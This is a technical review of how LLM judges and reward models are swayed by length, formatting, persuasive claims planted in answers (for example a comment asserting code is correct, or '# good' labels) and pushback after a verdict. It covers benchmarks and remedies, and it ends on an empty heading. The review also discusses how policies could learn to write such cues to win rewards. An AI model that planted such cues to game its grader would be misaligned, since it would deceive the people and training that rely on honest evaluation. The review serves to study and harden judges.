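The first step uses the formula κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of verdicts that match the human labels and p_e is the share that would match by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people on 84.8 percent of MT-Bench pairs but had a κ of only 0.489. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about a third, but that would give a κ of about 0.77. More likely, their agreement figure excludes ties and their κ includes them. With chance agreement of a third, a κ of 0.489 corresponds to about 66 percent agreement, which is what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

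### What each kind of test estimates

On ordinary answers, the correlation between length and a judge's verdicts mixes the judge's average preference for length with any real difference in quality between long and short answers. If longer answers tend to be better, even a perfect judge's verdicts will correlate with length. A correlation of zero can also hide a bias, if the judge rewards extra text in some pairs and penalizes it in others. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found both reactions in GPT-4o-mini. It always chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content, but marked an answer down when the extra text was obvious filler.

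Comparing judges with people partly separates length bias from answer quality. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers by 11.3 points more than human annotators did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more. Two smaller judges favored them slightly less than people did. When the annotators called a pair a tie but the judge chose a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time, which suggests that length often works as a tiebreaker.

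Another option is to compare accuracy on two kinds of pairs, as *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) does for judges of answers about images:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

Some judges now penalize length rather than reward it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on mathematics problems with correct solutions that were either concise or at least two to three times longer. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution 49.5 percent of the time when it was concise and 83.7 percent when it was verbose, a difference of 34.2 points. The four newer models picked the correct solution 7.5 to 25.0 points less often when it was verbose. A correction meant to cancel the effect of length left the DeBERTa model at about 46 percent on both kinds, so its apparent skill on the verbose solutions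 was almost entirely a preference for length.

The harshest test makes the wrong answer the longer one, much as Zhou and colleagues did for one of the cues in JudgeBiasBench. It estimates how often a judge fails when the longer answer is worse, but not how often such pairs occur. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three judges 500 such pairs based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 6.0 percent of them, gpt-oss-120b in 5.0 percent, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B in 23.6 percent. Some of these errors may be mistakes in mathematics rather than effects of length, since the researchers report accuracy only on pairs in which the wrong answer was longer.

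Four judges took part both in the study by Norman and colleagues and in one of the other tests:

| Judge | Correlation with length | Result of another test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0103 | Favored length 11.3 points more than people |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | Favored length 9.9 points more than people |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0032 | 6.0% errors when the wrong answer was longer |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0024 | 5.0% errors when the wrong answer was longer |

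For the two stronger judges at the bottom, the test results are roughly consistent and suggest that length has little effect, at least when one answer is plainly wrong. For the other two, the near-zero correlation is misleading. Xu and colleagues found a similar divide among 15 judges, with a strong preference for elaboration in several cheap models and none in the frontier models.

### Correcting a leaderboard instead of the judge

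Length bias appeared early in leaderboards. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9 percent when concise and 64.3 percent when detailed.

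To correct for length, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / sd(ΔL)) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

The first term is the difference in overall strength between model m and baseline b. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, sd(ΔL) is its standard deviation, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. The third term lets the gap between the models depend on the difficulty γₓ of instruction x. The researchers then set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the instructions to estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length.

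After the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent with the same two prompts. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The corrected score can still be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7 percent raw to 25.9 percent corrected. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw figure. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23 and 29 percent.

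The length correction uses a regression to adjust a model's average after GPT-4 Turbo has judged every pair, so the verdicts themselves don't change. A developer who uses the same judge for best-of-n or as a reward gets the uncorrected verdicts, so padding still helps. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers could use their method in training too, but they did not try it.

Xu and colleagues identify a deeper problem with this kind of correction. Suppose each answer i has its own quality θᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. If the judge has a preference c for elaboration, then, leaving aside the effect of order,

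P(a beats b) = σ( θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) )

If every elaborate answer were better by some amount δ, and c, the judge's preference for elaboration, were lower by δ, all the probabilities would stay the same. So no number of comparisons can show whether the elaborate answers are better or the judge just prefers elaboration. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons brought them no closer to telling which.

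The AlpacaEval regression avoids this problem by estimating one overall strength for each model rather than a separate quality for each answer. In effect, it assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, after adjusting for the difficulty of the instruction. When longer answers really are better, the regression removes that difference in quality along with the length bias.

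### Layout, markup and noise

Formatting includes both spacing and markup such as headings and bold text. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested spacing with an open-source tool from the research organization RAND. The tool uses a language model to change an answer's blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrase it, or change its length, then checks whether the judge's score matches the expected one. After testing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, the researchers concluded that changes in spacing harm judges' reliability more than paraphrasing does.

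Their own results only partly support this. The table shows the share of scores that were correct, averaged across the four judges. FORTRESS and HarmBench mostly require yes-or-no verdicts on safety, while PERSUADE consists of student essays that the judge scores from 1 to 6.

| Benchmark | Exact copies | Layout (mean of three tests) | Paraphrase | Longer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 83.3% | 78.3% | 57.5% | 65.0% |
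| HarmBench | 68.2% | 55.6% | 71.7% | 76.7% |
| PERSUADE | 37.5% | 42.5% | 60.0% | 42.5% |

On PERSUADE, the judges did no worse on altered layouts than on exact copies, so the low figure for layout doesn't show that they are sensitive to it. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than changing the layout. Only HarmBench clearly fits the conclusion, and with about ten items per test, differences of ten points can easily arise by chance. One of the three layout tests on PERSUADE, apparently the one that changes blank lines, deserves a larger trial because the judges' scores were off by 1.3 points on average, compared with 0.8 for exact copies.

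Formatting can affect people too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed votes in a French chatbot arena and found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19.0 percent higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the models and other formatting. Headers and lists had smaller effects. An LLM judge trained on such votes may learn the same preference, and measuring its agreement with more such votes would not reveal the problem.

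### Can a better prompt fix it?

Yin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first warned the judge about the bias in advance, the second used a separate model trained to detect bias to critique the verdict, and the third had the judge critique its own verdict and decide again. For the formatting test, a language model added equations, step headings and labels to the wrong answers and converted the correct ones to plain text. The figures are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer.

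| Judge | Cue | No remedy | Warning | Separate critic | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 97.2% |
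| Gemma 4 26B | Formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 88.6% | 95.6% |

Warnings worked well against fake citations, but they made almost no difference for length and formatting, where they slightly lowered accuracy in five of the six cases. Self-critique helped every time, and it helped most where the judge was weakest. It worked better when the judge was told which bias to look for. When Claude Opus 4.6 looked for "any systematic bias" instead, its accuracy on the length test rose only to 94.8 percent.

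These gains, like those from Zhou and colleagues' bias-aware training, may partly reflect a new bias against the cue, since a judge could do well on the length test just by choosing the shorter answer.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, examined the judge's stated reasons as well as its verdicts. They padded one of two summaries with redundant text and asked five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to compare the two. One prompt asked for a direct verdict, and another listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria. A third had the judge first write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then base its scores and verdict only on those notes, which it could not change.

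| Prompt | Shift in verdicts toward the padded summary | Explanations that matched the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Four criteria | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
| Evidence first | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

Listing the criteria made the judges easier to sway, even though conciseness was one of them. It also made their explanations more likely to reflect the cue, for instance by describing padding as detail. The judges would praise some unpadded summaries for their detail too, so padding doesn't account for all of these explanations. Still, a judge's explanation is a poor way to check whether length influenced the judge.

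The evidence-first prompt did best, partly because it produced many more ties. With that prompt, judges comparing unpadded summaries with the same content declared a tie in 82 to 94 percent of cases, which they almost never did with the direct prompt. A tie is the right verdict when the content is the same, but the experiment does not show whether the prompt would keep judges from preferring a padded bad summary to a good one.

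### What a tester should vary

To measure how length affects a judge, length and quality have to vary separately, which rarely happens in ordinary data. In 99.3 percent of the original human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also designed to be better. A judge that always picked the longer output would look almost perfect on such data. Xu and colleagues therefore write the same content at two lengths, which gives two values of x for one quality value and lets them estimate c from the comparisons.

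Pairing short and long versions of two answers gives four combinations: both short, both long, only the better one long, and only the worse one long. A judge that ignores length should be about equally accurate on all four. A judge that fails only when the worse answer is longer favors length, and one that fails only when the better answer is longer penalizes it. The tester should repeat this at several length ratios, with both elaborate wording and plain filler, since GPT-4o-mini reacted to these two kinds of added text in opposite ways.

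The quality gap between the two answers matters just as much. A tester can use pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, like those of Yin and colleagues, to see whether length can override a clear difference, and pairs that people call ties to see whether length decides close cases. Close cases are common when a policy produces many similar answers to the same prompt. The tester should also try more than one rubric, including the one the judge will use in practice, because a list of criteria can strengthen a judge's preference for padded answers.

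Each pair of answers should appear in both orders. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favored the first answer on average, but Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini strongly favored the second. If the padded answer always came second, GPT-4o-mini's position bias would look like a preference for length.

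## Can claims in an answer, or made after the verdict, change a judge's decision?

Both can, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers test for it. Some answers include claims about themselves, such as that an expert has checked them. The judge scores these claims along with the rest of the answer, so a policy can learn to write them. A challenge after the verdict is possible only if someone can reply to the judge. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, notes that most LLM judges today give a single verdict and probably never receive an objection. That would change if, for example, people could appeal to a judge that had removed their posts.

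### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions of mathematics problems, where persuasion cannot make an answer more correct. They had GPT-4o write solutions with an error in calculation, logic or notation for up to 100 problems from each of six benchmarks. Fourteen judges, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the added sentence.

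The researchers tried seven persuasion techniques. For four of the judges, the table gives the percentage change in score, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Technique | What the sentence claims | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved similar work before | +2.4 | +4.0 | +4.9 | +1.7 |
| Reciprocity | The author's effort deserves a fair return | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
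| Identity | A judge that values logic will agree | +1.5 | +1.1 | +4.6 | −0.1 |
| Authority | An expert has validated the solution | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.6 | −1.0 |
| Flattery | The judge is an expert | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| Pity | The author worked in hard conditions | +0.8 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

The largest rise for these judges on a single benchmark was 8.0 percent, when a consistency claim raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. That is a small increase, but under GRPO even a small bonus can drive training when the answers are otherwise equal.

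Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable and that larger models are not much safer. They overstate how vulnerable the judges are, because they count any rise in the average score as a successful attack and then average the size of the rise over the successes alone. A judge whose scores merely fluctuated would look vulnerable about half the time. GPT-4o's score rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark and fell in the other 28, for an average change of −0.7 percent. Still, claims of consistency and reciprocity raised its scores on most of the benchmarks.

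Model size had a mixed effect. On average, fewer kinds of claim raised scores from Qwen 2.5 72B than from the 14B version, because majority claims and appeals to pity lowered the larger model's scores. But consistency and reciprocity, the two techniques that worked best on both models, raised the larger model's scores more.

GPT-4o marked solutions down when they claimed that most people agreed with them. In the CALM tests, Ye and colleagues put the majority claim on a separate line after both answers, where it changed GPT-4o's verdicts more often than a rerun did. The placement may matter because a claim inside an answer can look like an attempt to win points rather than information from whoever set the task. A tester who wants to learn what a policy could exploit should put the claim inside the answer, where the policy could write it.

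In further tests with Qwen 2.5 14B, Hwang and colleagues found that combining the consistency and identity claims raised the judge's scores by 7.8 percent on average, about twice the sum of their separate effects. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because the judge worked the persuasive language into its justification. When the judge compared two solutions, a consistency claim raised one side's wins from 36 to 42 percent. Most of that gain came from ties, which fell from 23 to 17.5 percent. A six-point gain on only 100 questions is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that length often works as a tiebreaker.

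The experiment lacks a placebo control, such as a neutral sentence of similar length. It also lacks a control set of correct solutions, which would show whether the claims made the judge more lenient with all solutions or worse at distinguishing correct ones from incorrect ones.

### The same claim on correct and wrong code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 programming tasks from beginner contests in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one wrong human-written program for each task. The judge had to decide whether a program was correct using only the task description and the code, without running it.

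The researchers planted six cues, none of which affects what the program does:

- a comment that an expert wrote the code
- a comment that the code is correct
- a comment that a beginner wrote the code
- comments that misdescribe what the code does
- random 24-letter variable names
- a function that the program never uses

Of the six cues, the comment that the code is correct did the most to make judges accept a program. These are the results for Python, before and after the researchers added it:

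| Judge | Correct code accepted | Wrong code accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% | 73.9% → 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% | 71.6% → 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% | 72.5% → 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% | 66.3% → 70.7% |

The comment mostly made the judges more lenient and had little effect on how well they could tell correct code from wrong code. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong code a judge accepted, nearly doubled for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and more than doubled for Llama 3.1 70B. Their overall accuracy still rose slightly, because both had been too strict and now rejected less correct code. GPT-4o's overall accuracy suffered little.

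Testing only wrong code can be just as misleading. Comments that misdescribed the program cut GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong Python code from 36.9 to 17.5 percent, but they also cut its acceptance of correct code from 84.7 to 60.5 percent. A test on wrong code alone would have made this look like a large improvement. A tester therefore needs to measure shifts in both directions, on both correct and wrong answers, and keep them separate.

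When a judge is used to train a policy, its false-positive rate matters more than its overall accuracy. A policy that learned to add the comment would get higher rewards from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both correct and wrong programs, so training would reinforce the comment whether or not the code improved. This is plausible, since answers that argue for their own correctness do arise in training.

A claim of expertise affected judges' decisions much less than a plain claim of correctness. A comment crediting an expert changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct and wrong Python code by a percentage point or less, but one crediting a beginner lowered its acceptance of correct code from 64.2 to 53.2 percent. Larger models were not consistently harder to manipulate either. GPT-4o was more sensitive to misleading descriptions than GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3.1 70B was more sensitive to them than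 the 8B version, although the 8B version was more sensitive to the claim of correctness.

Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before giving its verdict on Python code. With that prompt, the claim that the code was correct raised its acceptance of wrong code by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. But its accuracy on code without any cue also fell, from 71.6 to about 66.8 percent.

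Other researchers build suites of deliberate attacks on judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks, along with defenses and other security uses of judges.

### Do judges that reason resist majority claims?

Reasoning helps judges resist such claims somewhat, but one of the main results supporting this is weaker than it appears. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the small model Qwen 3 4B with reasoning on and off, using 1,000 RewardBench examples. When they added a line stating that 90 percent of people preferred one of the answers, the judge kept its verdict in 91.8 percent of cases with reasoning and 86.6 percent without.

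The same experiment contains something close to a placebo. In another test, the added text was an irrelevant remark about one assistant volunteering at an animal shelter. The judge kept its verdict in 93.8 percent of those cases with reasoning and 89.2 percent without. Compared with the irrelevant remark, the majority claim changed only 2.0 points more verdicts with reasoning and 2.6 points more without. Most of the advantage of reasoning therefore seems to be general stability rather than resistance to social pressure. (The remark does flatter one assistant, so it isn't a perfect placebo.)

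Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found much larger effects. When they told the judge that most people favored the wrong answer, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73 to 37 percent on one preference dataset. They conclude that reasoning models are no more robust than ordinary ones on preference data, but in their results the reasoning models lost somewhat less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts. Averaged over four preference datasets, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 21 points and DeepSeek-V3 about 33. A reasoning model built from Llama 3.3 70B lost 28 points, and Llama 3.3 70B itself lost 37. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, lost only 7, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned.

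On multiple-choice questions with factual answers, majority claims lowered the judges' accuracy by only a few points on average. Claims of authority lowered it more, and reasoning did not reliably prevent this. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost about 11 points, compared with 22 for DeepSeek-V3, but the reasoning model built from Llama lost 20, compared with 14 for the original.

Authority claims for wrong answers also seemed to improve accuracy on one preference dataset, where GPT-4o went from 66 to 80 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation may have prompted a more careful check. Noise is a simpler explanation for much of the gain, because GPT-4o scored 76 percent on the same dataset without any cue in the majority experiment. A 10-point difference between two runs without a cue makes individual results in the study hard to trust.

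### Challenges after the verdict

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested whether a judge keeps its verdict when someone objects. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compared two answers to 100 prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Without an objection, only 2 of 200 verdicts changed when the judges saw the same input again, and none changed when the researchers neutrally asked them to reconsider.

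The researchers then challenged the judge by expressing doubt about the verdict, citing experts, or giving reasons. Each challenge favored one of the two answers, called the target. In the first protocol, the target was always the answer the judge had rejected. In the second, the researchers chose the target independently of the verdict, so about half of the challenges favored the answer the judge had picked.

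They measured two things. Persuasion susceptibility (PS) is the share of verdicts that change after a challenge. Directional steering (DS) compares how often the verdict matches the target after a challenge and after neutral reconsideration:

DS = P(verdict after challenge = target) − P(verdict after neutral request = target)

The Evaluation Robustness Score (ERS) combines them, counting only positive steering:

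ERS = 1 − ( α · PS + β · max(0, DS) )

The weights α and β add up to 1, and Dutta and Moharir set both to 0.5. In the second protocol, PS was 0.194 and DS was −0.018, which gives

ERS = 1 − ( 0.5 × 0.194 + 0.5 × 0 ) = 0.903

| Result | Target always opposed the verdict | Target chosen independently |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed | 49% | 19.4% |
| Verdicts changed when the challenge cited experts | 74% | 31.7% |
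| Net movement toward the target | 0.49 | −0.018 |
| ERS | 0.51 | 0.903 |

The same two judges look easy to manipulate in the first protocol and fairly robust in the second. In the first, every reversal is a move toward the target, so PS and DS are always equal and the score counts each reversal twice. That protocol can show that a verdict is easy to overturn, but not whether the judge followed the challenge or would have switched in response to any challenge.

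The second protocol can separate these explanations. In it, 19.4 percent of verdicts changed and the net movement toward the target was −1.8 points, so about 8.8 percent must have moved toward the target and 10.6 percent away from it. Oddly, judges changed their verdict more often when the challenge supported it (about 21 percent of cases) than when the challenge opposed it (about 18 percent). They seem to have treated almost any challenge as a sign that they were wrong. The wording may have contributed, because the appeals to authority mentioned experts who disagreed, which would be confusing if those experts favored the judge's own choice.

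The choice of target can't explain the whole gap between the protocols. If opposing challenges in the second protocol had still reversed 49 percent of the verdicts they disputed, they would have changed about 24 percent of all verdicts. The net movement toward the target would then have been close to +0.24, as long as supportive challenges changed nothing. Opposing challenges actually worked less than half as often as in the first protocol, so something else probably differed too, such as the wording of the challenges or the pairs of answers.

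The ERS doesn't show much of this. A judge that reversed every verdict with no net direction would score 0.5, almost the same as the judges in the first protocol. A judge that never changed a verdict would score 1, the maximum, even if every verdict were wrong and someone had pointed out the errors. PS and DS are more informative when reported separately.

Newer judges also change their verdicts when challenged. *Jagged Judges* tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as deciding whether a response is safe or whether a person or a model wrote a text. Verdicts changed 2 to 9 percent of the time on reruns and trivial changes to the prompt, but 25 to 71 percent under scripted challenges. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge without pressure, changing 2 percent of its verdicts, but it changed 44 percent under sustained pressure. Stability without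 pressure is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will respond to an objection.

These rates are for difficult cases that the researchers deliberately selected, and every challenge opposed the first verdict. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, scripted challenges changed 12 to 20 percent of verdicts, compared with 18 to 29 percent on the difficult cases. The study's highest figures, 62 to 91 percent, come from a model that adapted its arguments over ten turns. A verdict counted as changed if any of three such persuaders succeeded, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical conversation.

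### When is it right to give way?

A judge should change its verdict when someone points out a real mistake, so a high reversal rate is not a fault in itself. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule as an ideal reference for how far a new piece of information should move a belief:

odds after objection = odds before × P(objection if right) / P(objection if wrong)

Suppose a judge has an 80 percent chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. If critics object to 60 percent of wrong verdicts and 20 percent of right ones, an objection lowers the odds to 4 to 3, or a 57 percent chance. The judge should be less confident but keep its verdict. If critics object to 90 percent of wrong verdicts and 10 percent of right ones, an objection lowers the chance to 31 percent, and the judge should switch.

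When a test challenges every first verdict, an objection is equally likely whether the verdict is right or wrong. The objection itself is then no evidence against the verdict, and only the reasons given for it should count. But the judge isn't told that every verdict is challenged. Outside the test, people may well object more often to wrong verdicts, so it could be sensible for a judge to give some weight to an objection without reasons, even though this looks like a weakness in the test results.

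Researchers need to know which first verdicts were right to separate correction from capitulation. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged them with another model's answer. They measured how often a model gave way when it had been wrong (F_wrong) and when it had been right (F_right), and called the difference the correction rate. When the challenge included full reasoning, F_wrong averaged 66.4 percent and F_right averaged 45.2 percent, for a correction rate of about 21 points. Asserting that another answer was right, without giving reasons, persuaded the models more often, 84.5 percent of the time overall, but the correction rate was lower, at 17 points.

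A positive correction rate doesn't guarantee that challenges improve accuracy. If a share p of first verdicts is right, and the challenger is right whenever the judge is wrong, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) · F_wrong − p · F_right

Kim and Khashabi balanced their data so that roughly half of the first answers were right, and with this balance, challenges helped. If judges gave way at the same rates, challenges would lower the accuracy of any judge that was right more than about 60 percent of the time, because there would be more correct verdicts to overturn.

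This also changes the meaning of one of Dutta and Moharir's results. In their first protocol, 64 percent of the human-labeled reversals moved away from the human preference, which they call harmful. But 68 percent of the first verdicts had been right, so reversing verdicts at random would have been harmful 68 percent of the time. The judges reversed 54 percent of their wrong verdicts and 45 percent of their right ones, a correction rate of 9 points. They distinguished good challenges from bad ones slightly better than chance, but far too little to make up for the right verdicts they lost. The finding in *Jagged Judges* that 56 to 63 percent of reversals under scripted challenges were harmful needs the same comparison with the judges' initial accuracy.

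The format of a challenge also affects whether a judge accepts it. Seven of the eight models that Kim and Khashabi tested accepted a rival argument more often when a user raised it as a follow-up than when they had to choose between it and their own answer, shown side by side. On average, they accepted it 56.1 percent of the time as a follow-up and 43.6 percent side by side, and the side-by-side format had the higher correction rate. Presenting both arguments together in a new conversation is therefore a better way to have a judge reconsider.

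A better test would challenge both correct and incorrect first verdicts, using both strong and weak challenges. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) does part of this by distinguishing two kinds of change. Unsupported yielding is abandoning a correct answer after an objection that adds no information, and rational updating is correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Adding challenges that support the first verdict, as Dutta and Moharir did, would also reveal judges that switch whenever anyone questions them.

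Without such a split, a judge that rarely changes its decision, even when it is wrong, can look like a good one. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on questions about images, not as judges. It found that Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least likely to give in to false assertions but also the least likely to accept a correction. Grok 4.6 resisted false assertions about as well and accepted many more corrections.

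## What kind of robustness do judge and reward-model benchmarks test?

Most of these benchmarks test whether a judge can pick the better of two answers when the worse one looks as good or better. Designers build these pairs in several ways. A judge can fail on them because it is biased or because it can't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. All of the benchmarks fix the answers in advance, so a good score doesn't show how the judge would handle answers tailored to it.

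### Pairs with one defensible verdict

LLMBar, a benchmark from 2023, pairs an answer that follows the user's instruction with a more polished one that does not. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair with the same structure, in which the user asks for the names of two ocean animals. The better answer is "Dolphin and shark," and the worse one is a fuller sentence that lists sharks, whales and dolphins. Deciding which is better hardly depends on taste, because anyone can count the animals. But a judge that picks the fuller sentence may prefer polish or may have missed that the user wanted two animals, and we can't tell which from pairs like this.

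*JudgeBench* pairs a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so differences in polish give a judge little clue to which is correct. The researchers took hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, sampled several answers to each from GPT-4o, and kept only the questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly. They reasoned that a model that can't reliably solve a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their formatting, so they had GPT-4o-mini check the grading and dropped the cases where the two disagreed. This left 350 pairs, 154 of them on knowledge. A second set has 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *AdaJudge* (2026).

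An LLM judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore scores zero, and one that flips a coin each time scores 25 percent. A reward model gives the same verdict in either order, so it would score 50 percent by guessing. The same score is therefore more impressive from an LLM judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o at 59.8 percent, averaged over the four subjects, and the reasoning model o3-mini at 86.2 percent on its highest setting. GPT-4o may have been at a disadvantage because the benchmark included only questions that it had sometimes got wrong.

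JudgeBench mostly measures error rather than bias, so a judge with a high score may still be swayed by cues such as the invented books that influenced Claude Opus 5.5 in Subramanian's tests.

### Collected pairs and their shortcuts

The first RewardBench, released in 2024, took less work to build because it drew mostly on existing datasets, including LLMBar. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and it became the standard test for reward models. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the chosen answer in such collections often comes from a stronger model than the rejected one, so a judge can do well by recognizing the stronger model's style.

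Wu and colleagues found a cruder shortcut in the mathematics pairs. Every correct solution had its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one had it under the heading "# Answer". When they swapped the formats, the accuracy of one leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 95 to 73 percent. A model that relied only on format would have fallen to about zero, so this one also used the content, but part of its high score came from the format difference. Another model, InternLM2-20B, did equally well with either format.

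### Edits that should change nothing

The format swap is one of 28 edits that Wu and colleagues applied to RewardBench pairs. Each edit should preserve the meaning of the answers, or at least which one is better. Most edits change both answers in the same way, so any loss of quality affects both. The researchers tested seven reward models and three LLM judges that rank high on RewardBench, and measured how much their accuracy dropped after each edit. The table shows two of the reward models and one of the judges.

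| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Critic-70B (LLM judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and answers | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

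In the second-to-last row, adding the comment "# bad" to both programs did almost no harm, so extra clutter can't explain the collapse in the last row. CALM and JudgeBiasBench lack this kind of placebo edit. Confusion alone would push a judge's accuracy toward 50 percent, so a judge that gets only 22 percent right must be following the labels.

Failures on some other edits have less to do with bias. One edit encodes the prompt by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and a judge may be unable to decode it. Llama 3 70B generated the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a few by hand, so some of the loss in the second row may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

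The drop in accuracy can be negative. Appending phrases such as "and true is true", which should have had no effect, raised the accuracy of the reward model QRM-Llama3.1-8B from 71 to 83 percent. By this measure, the model looks more robust than one whose accuracy didn't change at all.

Wu and colleagues also report that the reward model that was most accurate before the edits lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four of the seven reward models started within about a point of each other on the full set, and a tiny change in accuracy can reorder models that close.

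To make a reward model more robust, they trained it to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. With s as the human score and α as the weight on similarity, the training minimizes

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

On RewardBench's harder chat prompts, this cut the average drop in accuracy from 16.6 to 8.7 points. The new model was less accurate than an ordinary one before the edits (66.4% against 70.6%) but more accurate after them (57.7% against 54.1%). The benefit extended to edits that are very different from paraphrases.

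### RM-Bench: three styles and nine comparisons

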